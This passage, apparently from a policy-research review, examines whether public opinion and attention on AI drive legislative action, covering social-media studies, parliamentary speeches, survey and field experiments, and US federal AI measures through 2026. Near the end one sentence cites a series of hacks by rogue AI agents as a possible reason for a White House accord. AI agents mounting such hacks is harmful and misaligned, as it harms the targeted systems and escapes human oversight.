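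The keywords show what people talk about but not what they want. "Growth" and "disrupt" are both on the innovation list, so an investor who welcomes AI and a taxi driver who fears it will disrupt the taxi trade can both count as posting about innovation. In the terms of the earlier regression, the study measures something like salience (S) but not opinion (O).

The people who post are also not representative of the public. Schiff notes that Twitter users are more likely than average to be male, young, educated and urban, and may be more liberal. People who use #AI are probably a narrower group still, many of whom work in technology or want to sell something. Schiff defends using Twitter by arguing that politically active people matter most for accountability, and Twitter users do resemble people who vote and contact politicians. On that reading, the study is about an interested minority.

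Journalists, academics and campaign groups are more plausible sources of Congress's increased attention to AI ethics than people using the hashtag. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of AI posts using the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half in Congress, but only from 5 or 6% to about 8% among the public. The *New York Times* was already discussing ethics in about 70% of its AI articles at the start of that period.

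### Outside events

The most serious objection to studies of this kind is that an outside event can move both series. Suppose each presidential order on AI prompts 3,000 extra posts from the public and 2 from Congress. A researcher who doesn't know about the orders will find one more congressional post for every 1,500 public ones, even if no member of Congress ever reads a constituent's post.

Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out elections and dramatic events, but thinks it plausible that AI comes to people's attention mostly through the media and each other. The VAR includes the *New York Times*, which would cover most major events, but its count of AI articles is a rough measure of them. A product launch may produce a single article and many posts, and the article may appear in a different week from the posts.

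Daily data help establish the order of events, but they can mislead about whether the public or politicians lead. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, people can post about it within minutes, while a senator's office may need a day to agree on a statement. The public would then appear to lead, although both were reacting to the crash. Politicians would appear to lead if they had advance notice, as they often do of a bill or a hearing.

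A researcher could reduce the problem by listing major AI events beforehand and leaving out the weeks around them, or by studying bursts of public attention that no event explains. Neither method would remove it entirely.

### Whom legislators follow

In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) applied a finer version of the same approach to general politics. They collected 651,116 posts by members of Congress in 2013 and 2014, used an algorithm to group the words into topics, and kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence, student debt and the Affordable Care Act. AI was not among them. They measured the share of attention each issue received each day from each party in Congress, 36 media outlets and four groups of the public.

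The study sampled separate groups of users to see which part of the public legislators take their lead from. The general public was a random sample of about 25,000 American users. The attentive public was 10,000 people who followed at least one of five major news outlets. Party supporters were 10,000 people for each party who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party.

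The VAR used every group's attention over the previous seven days. The table shows the cumulative response in Congress over 15 days, in percentage points, to a one-time increase of 10 percentage points in a group's attention to an issue.

| Group that raised its attention | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the member's own party | about 3 | about 3 |
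| Supporters of the other party | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Barberá and colleagues found that legislators were more likely to follow the public than to lead it. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention to an issue by 10 points, for example, Republican supporters raised theirs by only 1.25. The researchers also conclude that legislators rarely follow the general public, though in their table the general public's effect is at least half that of party supporters. But the average Twitter user pays so little attention to politics that a 10-point rise hardly ever happens. They also note that politicians, who talk about politics far more, make large shifts more often than the public does, so the public's bigger effect per point does not mean that it sets the agenda most of the time.

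Barberá and colleagues found that legislators followed their own supporters more closely on the issues those supporters discussed most. They found no such pattern for the general public, and at most a very weak one for the attentive public. Salience therefore seemed to make legislators more responsive mainly to their party's supporters.

Schiff reads the AI results as contradicting this study because public attention to AI did predict congressional attention, but the two probably conflict less than they seem to. People who use #AI chose to join a discussion, so they are more like the attentive public than a random sample. The contrast may also come from the methods, since Schiff's clearest result is a same-week correlation, while the 2019 study predicts attention from earlier days.

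If legislators follow their supporters, Democrats in Congress should feel more pressure to talk about AI than Republicans, because in Pew's October poll supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call it very important to their vote. Barberá and colleagues also found that media attention predicted what both parties discussed next, and that the media in turn followed party supporters more than other groups. Legislators could therefore respond to supporters through media coverage, without reading their posts.

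The public may have less influence where parties are stronger. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 74 pieces, academics wrote 31, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while four had authors from both companies and universities. The paper describes the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI. It also cites earlier research which found that Swedish voters followed the parties' views on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s, rather than the reverse. Counts of opinion pieces are weak evidence of influence, because editors like to publish professors on technical subjects, but they do suggest that experts may lead both politicians and voters.

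### Speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments

The posts Schiff studied are at least seven years old, and politicians have said far more about AI since. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Germany, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya.

They searched the speeches using lists of words for AI, automation and related technologies in many languages, which produced 19,411 candidates. They kept the lists broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since irrelevant ones could be discarded later. A large language model then classified each candidate by whether it concerned AI's effects on work, without information on the speaker's party family, leaving 5,317 speeches. The model's relevance classifications matched a human coder's on 97.8% of 538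 speeches, and a second human coder's on 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

Speeches flagged as possibly about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. These figures slightly overstate attention to AI because some flagged speeches were not really about it. The share of flagged speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two percentages for each period shows that speeches about AI and work tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19% to 0.57%, and accounted for roughly 60% of the increase in talk about AI. Jobs are also among the public's main worries about AI, but the study did not measure public attention, so it cannot show that parliaments were following voters.

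Parties differed less in how much they talked about AI and work than in what they said it meant. Liberal parties gave it the most attention and green and radical-left parties the least, but the gaps were small enough to be chance. Among speeches with a clear judgement, about nine in ten by the radical left described AI as a threat to workers. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86% of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often. (A speech could mention both.)

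Of the responses to AI that party speakers proposed, 55.2% were to support adoption and investment, 21.8% to regulate or restrict AI, 20.6% to train workers and 2.3% to compensate those who lose out. Governing parties favoured adoption somewhat more than opposition parties did, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year.

In their speeches, radical-right parties emphasized national competitiveness, much like the mainstream right, and did not speak up for workers who fear automation. Research has repeatedly linked exposure to automation with votes for the radical right, so this is evidence against the idea that politicians simply pass on their supporters' concerns. However, these voters may have chosen the party for other reasons, such as immigration.

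The balance of proposals also seems to conflict with polls in which majorities of Americans want more regulation. Chueri and Törnberg decline to call this a gap in representation, because the surveys and speeches cover different countries and dates. The speeches in this part of the study also concern only work, and a parliament could promote AI in offices while restricting chatbots for children.

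### What attention studies imply for each account

These studies support at most the first step of the salience-only account. Schiff's results are compatible with public interest in AI prompting Congress to talk about it, but an outside event could explain them equally well. They cannot show that the talk led to action, and given what Bevan and Jennings found about speeches and laws, a link with posts probably overstates the link with policy.

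The amount of attention legislators give AI also doesn't show which policies they favor. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes members of both American parties who invoke a race with China to justify very different policies. Keyword coding would put all of their speeches under the competition frame. In the 33 parliaments, the radical left and the mainstream right gave AI and work similar amounts of attention but drew opposite conclusions. More talk about AI could therefore lead to stricter rules in one country and to subsidies in another, depending on who governs.

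Witness lists from hearings give some support to the organised-interest account. The number of AI witnesses before Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Industry's share nearly tripled to 37%, making it the largest group, while the share from universities fell to 15%. Each hearing has room for only a few witnesses. The six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 examined in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) had 21 in total. A company that testifies can explain its preferred rules to the people who would write them. But committees also call executives to criticise them, so industry's growing share could reflect hostility as well as access.

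Chueri and Törnberg's exploratory grouping of the parliamentary speeches by subject is consistent with this. More than half of the content about threats to workers concerned lost jobs and income. Yet the largest subject among calls for regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media (36.1%), ahead of safeguards against job losses (27.2%). This may be because writers, musicians and publishers have associations that can turn a grievance into a specific demand, while office workers who fear losing their jobs to AI often do not. The researchers did not test this explanation.

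None of these studies measures what the public wants, so they cannot test the opinion-plus-salience account. The closest evidence is that legislators followed their supporters more on issues those supporters cared about. To test the account with posts, a researcher would need to record whether each member of the public wanted stricter or looser rules and check whether members of Congress moved in that direction. Counting congressional posts would not be enough, since a member who posts more about AI may be defending it.

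## Experiments on citizens and legislators

Outside events can move voters and politicians at the same time. Experiments get around this problem by randomly assigning who receives a message. If enough people take part, those who receive it and those who do not will be much alike in everything else, including the news they have seen. Some experiments give citizens a message about AI and measure whether they ask more of politicians. Others give legislators information and measure whether they take an interest or vote differently.

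### Political speeches and a petition

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether politicians could mobilise voters by talking about AI. They publicly registered their plan and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. Everyone else read one of three short speeches by an invented politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

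- **Optimistic (2,773 people).** Automation and AI will raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician promises to promote them.
- **Pessimistic (2,650 people).** Jobs will disappear, wages will fall and "tech tycoons" will collect the benefits, so the politician promises to protect workers.
- **Balanced (2,691 people).** Nobody knows which of these will happen, and the politician promises to do some of both.

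Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and which of nine policies they preferred. They could also sign one of three petitions on Change.org, a real petition website. Each petition matched one of the three speeches. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points ("n.s." again means not significant).

| | Control group | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
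|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Would sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (n.s.) |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | 12% | −1.3 (n.s.) | −3.4 | −0.9 (n.s.) |
| Would sign the balanced petition | 16% | +0.6 (n.s.) | +1.3 (n.s.) | +0.8 (n.s.) |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | −1.4 (n.s.) | +0.9 (n.s.) |

The speeches changed opinions easily. The pessimistic one also made people 12.1 percentage points more likely to give job losses as a reason for intervening. But no speech made people more willing to sign, and two made them less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI lowers its potential to mobilise voters, which would explain why party leaders have said so little about it.

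Battiston and colleagues base their explanation on the opinions that respondents gave before reading the speeches, which mostly weakened those opinions. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who initially had no clear view. A party that campaigns on AI would therefore push voters towards the middle, whereas parties usually look for themes that divide voters. They add that nobody yet knows who will gain and lose from AI, so parties do not know which voters to court.

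The results support a narrower conclusion than that politicising AI lowers willingness to sign, because both speeches that lowered it contained good news about AI. The pessimistic speech is the closest to what a campaigner for regulation would say. Its estimated effect was +0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to +3.4, so there is no clear evidence that it either mobilised people or discouraged them.

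Persuasion may also explain part of the fall. The optimistic speech reduced signing of the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, most of the total drop of 3.0. Someone who hears that AI will create jobs has less reason to sign against it, even if they are just as interested in the issue. In the terms of the earlier regression, a speech can change both opinion (O) and salience (S). Battiston and colleagues did not ask respondents to weigh AI against other issues after reading, so they cannot tell how much of the effect came through each.

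One result looks more like the salience-only account. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education policies. Bringing up AI may make people want more done, whatever the speaker recommends. But respondents could tick as many policies as they liked, and they may have ticked more simply because they had just read a politician's promises.

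The fall in willingness to sign was statistically significant only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered it by 5.1 points. The optimistic speech lowered it by 1.4 points in Germany and 1.9 in Italy, and the balanced speech by 2.2 points in Germany and 3.0 in Italy. These results don't establish that the effect is specific to the United States, because Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the countries. For the optimistic speech, the gap between the American and German results is 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.0.

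People over 65 reacted differently from the rest. The pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign by 6.7 points, and all of the gain went to the pessimistic petition. Battiston and colleagues tested three speeches on a dozen subgroups, so one or two significant results would turn up by chance. Still, the finding fits the Fox News poll in which older voters were the most likely to call AI regulation urgent.

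### From willingness to signatures

Unlike most survey experiments, this study used real petitions. At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link to the petition they had chosen. About 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign one, but only 320 people (2.8%) did, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said yes. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

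Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the speeches, so every effect in the table concerns what people said they would do. Matching them would not have helped much, because if signatures fell in the same proportion as willingness, they would drop from about 2.8% to 2.6%, and detecting that reliably would take more than 100,000 people in each group. The researchers had wanted to show the link straight after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, which probably reduced the number of signatures.

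The quiz on the speeches probably also drove people away. Only the three groups that read a speech had to pass it, and they ended up 16 to 20% smaller than the control group. The people who gave up were younger, poorer and less educated than those who stayed. If they were also the least engaged, losing them would have made the remaining readers look more willing to sign, so the dropout is unlikely to explain a fall in signing. The fall was slightly larger when Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match.

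The effects on opinion did not last. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the respondents that ended in January 2025, the four groups no longer differed significantly in how many wanted politicians to intervene (p = 0.80). Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, but the simplest explanation is that people forgot the three-paragraph speech.

### Which messages people find most compelling

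Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

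Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came close behind and performed the most consistently. Weapons came in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk lost more often than they won, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

This method forces people to choose, so they cannot call every message compelling. But the scores are relative. A message about jobs would beat one about extinction if the two led 200 and 100 people in 1,000 to contact their representative, and it would also win if the numbers were two and one. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message, so they cannot tell these cases apart. Their finding that jobs and children "mobilize" people shows only that people preferred those messages.

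With three messages per theme, the wording of a single message can also lower a theme's score. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, in which a user describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. The other two messages won and lost about equally often. The wording of the existential risk messages may likewise have lowered that theme's score. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score to people's tendency to avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot relate to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI.

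| | Battiston and colleagues | Trippenbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Who and when** | 11,418 people in three countries, October–November 2024 | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 |
| **What they compared** | One speech with no speech | Messages with one another |
| **Main outcome** | Stated willingness to sign a real petition | Choice of the most and least compelling message |
| **Observed behaviour** | 320 signatures, not matched to speeches | None |
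| **What the design can show** | Whether a speech changes willingness to act | Which message people prefer |

The two studies' findings about jobs seem to conflict. The pessimistic speech was almost entirely about jobs and wages, the winning theme in the message test, yet it did not measurably increase willingness to sign. This may be because fear of losing work to technology grew in the year between the surveys, or because a politician's speech works differently from a campaign slogan. But a message can also beat five alternatives without persuading anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

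Other experiments found similar results. Battiston and colleagues cite Borwein and co-authors, who found that offshoring increased support for candidates who promise to protect workers more than technological change did. They also cite Anelli and co-authors, who showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Showing people that AI can do their work may therefore change their policy views when a general warning would not.

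The experiments mostly leave in doubt whether advocates should raise the salience of AI risk. They provide no good evidence that a single message about AI produces pressure on politicians, and they cannot show what effect months of news coverage would have.

### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, nearly all of them. Each office received one of six emails, assigned at random. The emails varied in strategy (a story, expert information or only the think tank's background) and issue frame (technological competition or ethics). *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes some of the stories, including ones about growing competition with China and the wrongful arrest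 of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The emails also invited the offices to a webinar in December 2021.

Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar, or attending it. Compared with emails that gave only background, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 offices in 1,000 had engaged with the background email, 134 would have engaged with a story. Schiff and Schiff found no significant difference between stories and expert information, or between the ethical and the economic frame.

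Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, as did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Legislatures with fewer resources were thus harder to inform, though they probably needed the help more.

The experiment shows that an outside group can cause legislators to pay attention to AI, which fits the first stage of either the salience-only or the organised-interest account. However, the sender was a think tank, and the emails did not tell legislators what their constituents wanted. Legislators were as willing to read about ethics as about competition when emailed about it, so indifference to the subject probably does not explain why Schiff's study of posts found no clear link between the public's talk about AI ethics and that of Congress. State offices in 2021 may differ from Congress in 2018, though, and a click is a very weak sign of interest.

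### Telling legislators what their voters want

The most direct test of responsiveness comes from New Mexico, where Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session of the legislature. They then sent district-by-district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators. Legislators who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

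Under the opinion-plus-salience account, legislators ignore opinion on minor issues because voters are not paying attention. In the New Mexico experiment, the obstacle seems to have been that legislators did not know what voters wanted. Many followed opinion once they learned it, even though the survey did not make voters care more about the issue. The result is also hard to reconcile with the salience-only account, because legislators moved towards what their own districts wanted, not simply towards action.

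The size of the effect is less certain. Legislators who received the results could share them with colleagues who had not, which would make the two halves vote more alike and hide part of the effect. An earlier reanalysis that allowed for this put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016) corrected that reanalysis because a coding error had made the results in two of its figures wrong, so the doubled estimate is not safe to use.

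A later attempt to inform legislators on a larger scale failed. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts, 11% opened it in the first of two studies and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views. Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information.

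The two findings are compatible if the effect of polling depends on how legislators receive it. New Mexico's legislators got figures on proposals they were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter's had to seek out general information that was not tied to a vote. Even in their first study, at most about 260 legislators opened the dashboard, so the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy. The null results do show that legislators will not go looking for polls, so an advocacy group that publishes a survey on AI regulation probably cannot count on politicians to find and read it.

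### How far officials misjudge voters

Legislators who don't look at polls still have an impression of what voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) measured those impressions in 3,765 surveys of American politicians in 2012 and 2014. The surveys asked politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with a given policy, and Broockman and Skovron compared the answers with estimates from a national survey of 56,200 people. Some of the 2014 results are below.

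| Policy | Support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Employers may refuse birth control cover on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
| Police may question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

On every policy, politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was. Both Democrats and Republicans made this mistake, though Republicans accounted for more of it. Politicians could generally tell which districts were more liberal, but they placed nearly all of them too far to the right.

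This has an awkward consequence for the regressions described earlier. Net support for background checks was about +0.69, and politicians' guesses imply about −0.03. If y = 10·O·S and salience is 0.5, true opinion would produce 3.4 new measures, while a legislator who faithfully followed the perceived opinion would produce slightly fewer than none. Suppose every politician underestimates net support by the same amount, d. Policy then follows

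y = 10·(O − d)·S = 10·O·S − 10·d·S

A researcher who uses real poll figures in the equation would find a coefficient of −10d on salience and might conclude that public attention reduces regulation. But the coefficient would arise because politicians tried to follow voters and misjudged their views.

Broockman and Skovron trace the error partly to who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member, and Republican politicians heard from Republicans especially often. Broockman and Skovron also cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. A call conveys both opinion and salience, since people call about issues they care about.

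This evidence does not imply that politicians underestimate support for AI regulation. Broockman and Skovron say that the misperceptions they found could shrink or reverse when different people become politically active. The people who call legislators about AI are likely to be the few who care most, such as opponents of a local data centre. A legislator could therefore have an accurate idea of opinion on data centres but only a vague idea of opinion on audits of advanced models.

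Officials may also assume that voters share their views. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas reports that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimate how much the public agrees with them. If that holds for AI, state officials who are sceptical of regulation will believe that voters are sceptical too.

### What officials themselves think about AI

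Researchers could directly test how accurately officials perceive public opinion on AI by asking them to estimate support for particular rules and comparing their guesses with polls, as Broockman and Skovron did for guns and marriage. Two surveys do something similar but ask officials for their own opinions.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

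These figures roughly match the 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans who wanted stricter regulation in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, though the wording and the years differ. Officials also shared the public's pessimism about work, with 48% expecting AI to reduce jobs in their community and 17% expecting it to add them. In Battiston and colleagues' control group of ordinary citizens from three countries, 66% expected AI to reduce jobs and 24% expected it to add them.

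That agreement is not evidence of responsiveness, since ChatGPT's arrival could have changed the minds of both groups. It does count against the idea that private opposition to regulation among politicians, at least local ones, explains the shortage of AI laws. A better explanation may be that they did not feel ready. More than half (52%) said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

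State legislators are more divided by party over how to regulate AI than over whether to start now. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight or self-regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for building up the government's expertise in AI was also about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Among voters, the Program for Public Consultation found a gap between the parties of only six points on creating a federal AI agency.

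Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and the two questions differ, so the contrast is suggestive at best. It suggests that responsiveness could fail when a Republican legislator agrees with constituents that AI needs rules but votes against the agency that most constituents say they want. Asked whom they should listen to on AI policy, Republican legislators ranked private companies far higher than Democratic legislators did, and they also ranked members of the public higher.

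### What random assignment adds and leaves out

A panel study of AI laws has to compare states or countries that differ in wealth, party control and much else, and it can adjust only for the differences someone has measured. Random assignment balances the unmeasured differences too. Experiments also make the order of events clear. Legislators in New Mexico received the poll before they voted, whereas the order was unclear in the six-country climate study. Researchers can also vary opinion on AI regulation, which hardly varies outside experiments because it is lopsided nearly everywhere. Battiston and colleagues raised it in one group and lowered it in another within the same month.

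But researchers can randomly assign only small interventions. In an experiment, one person reads a speech alone on a screen, whereas in a real campaign friends, reporters and rival politicians argue about the message and companies pay for a reply. Campaigns may influence government mostly by giving legislators the sense that everyone is talking about AI, which experiments on separate individuals cannot create. Time is another limit. The speeches had no detectable effect on opinion by the follow-up, while in Western Europe the effect of public concern on health spending built up over three years.

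Party pressure can also outweigh what legislators learn about voters. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2021 Colorado bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations testified on one side and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups on the other, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. Sending a poll to each legislator's office might have changed little. Legislators may be freer to follow their districts on a one-off spending proposal in a summer session, such as the one in New Mexico.

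None of these experiments measured whether a policy was adopted. The New Mexico study comes closest, because it counted votes, but changing individual votes alters the law only when the result is close.

A field experiment could in principle test the interaction between opinion and salience. Researchers would send a random half of legislators a district poll on an AI bill. Separately, they would send a random half evidence that voters in the district care about AI. Suppose the poll shifts votes towards constituents' views by 2 percentage points on its own and by 8 when legislators also know that voters care. The interaction is then 6 points. With four equal groups and votes split about evenly, its standard error is roughly 2/√N, where N is the number of legislators. For the same 80% chance of detection as in the AI panel described earlier, N would have to be about 8,700, but the United States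 has only about 7,300 state legislators.

Researchers could use fewer legislators if they followed each one through several votes and adjusted for party, which predicts many votes. They would also need bills that reach a vote in many states. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, of which 14 became law.

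## Case evidence from the United States, 2023 to 2026

Researchers cannot feasibly run an experiment on enough legislators to test how opinion and salience interact, but US cases offer rougher evidence. In polls from 2025 and 2026, majorities of both parties wanted stricter AI rules, while public attention to AI varied by year, by aspect of the issue and perhaps by place. If opinion is similar and government action differs, salience may be the reason. But Congress, state legislatures and town ballots also differ in who can block a measure, who lobbies and how directly voters decide, so the order of events and other changes at the time matter.

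### Congress and the White House

| Date | Federal measure | Stage | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate vote on a moratorium on state AI laws | Senate rejects the proposal | Leaves state rules in place |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Adopted | Looser |
| December 2025 | AI provisions in the annual defence act | Adopted | Rules for military and intelligence agencies |
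| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | Stricter, but not binding |
| November 2026 | Permitting and electricity bill covering data centres | Senate votes to take it up | Mixed |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Draft changes and an outline | Stricter |

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. None of the three accounts predicted such a lopsided vote. Much of the AI industry wanted the moratorium, so the strict organised-interest account would have predicted that it would survive. The other two accounts predict a strong response only when many voters care, and in 2025 few did. The salience Leicht describes was mostly alarm among organised groups. Federalism fits the vote at least as well, since a senator who does not want to regulate AI may still want to protect the home state's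 power to do so.

Five months later, President Trump pursued the same goal by executive order. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president cannot cancel a state law this way, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) points out, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost money can still discourage legislators. The order went against the public's general demand for more regulation, though poll results on federal preemption depend on how the question is worded.

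The order fits the organised-interest account, which covers officials as well as firms, though here the officials' own views may have mattered more than lobbying. In February 2026 the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill in Utah, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. A Republican had sponsored the bill as a child-safety measure, and AI companies did not seem particularly worried about it. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, 89% of Trump voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the technology industry's growth.

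Trump's tone changed in the autumn. On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures: internal controls on advanced models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no penalties, and the companies did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards the auditors would apply.

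The accord came after rising public concern. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump had previously dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a hoax and that his officials had distrusted outside evaluators. The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Politicians' statements therefore moved towards public opinion, as the salience-only and opinion-plus-salience accounts both predict. But the companies gave up little, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators. A series of hacks by rogue AI agents in the preceding months could also explain the accord's timing, even without an approaching election.

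Members of Congress proposed many AI bills. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy wanted to require a kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. This fits Bevan and Jennings's finding on speeches and laws.

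Congress passed some AI provisions in December 2025, when few voters were paying attention. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes a defence act with provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Lawmakers pass a defence act every year, so the provisions did not need public pressure to reach a vote. They also apply mainly to government agencies, so they are little evidence of whether Congress would regulate companies without public attention.

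### What the midterms changed in Washington

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on advanced AI, would still have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan proposed keeping stricter state laws in force and overriding only weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

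Other lawmakers took the same position. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties and let the government stop a model that poses an immediate danger. States could go further. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December, Congress had still not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

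Party control is the most obvious reason for the change. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, so Trahan needs fewer Republican votes. This is the route Stimson and colleagues describe in which voters change policy by replacing politicians.

It is doubtful that AI caused the replacement. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. But the Republican pollster quoted by Mills put AI at 1% among the things that drove votes. Both can be right because the questions differ. If prices and dissatisfaction with Trump decided the election, a strict AI law in 2027 would match what most people want, but public opinion on AI would not have caused it.

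Such a law would also be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Congress could therefore fail to pass a law because of these thresholds even if public attention kept rising.

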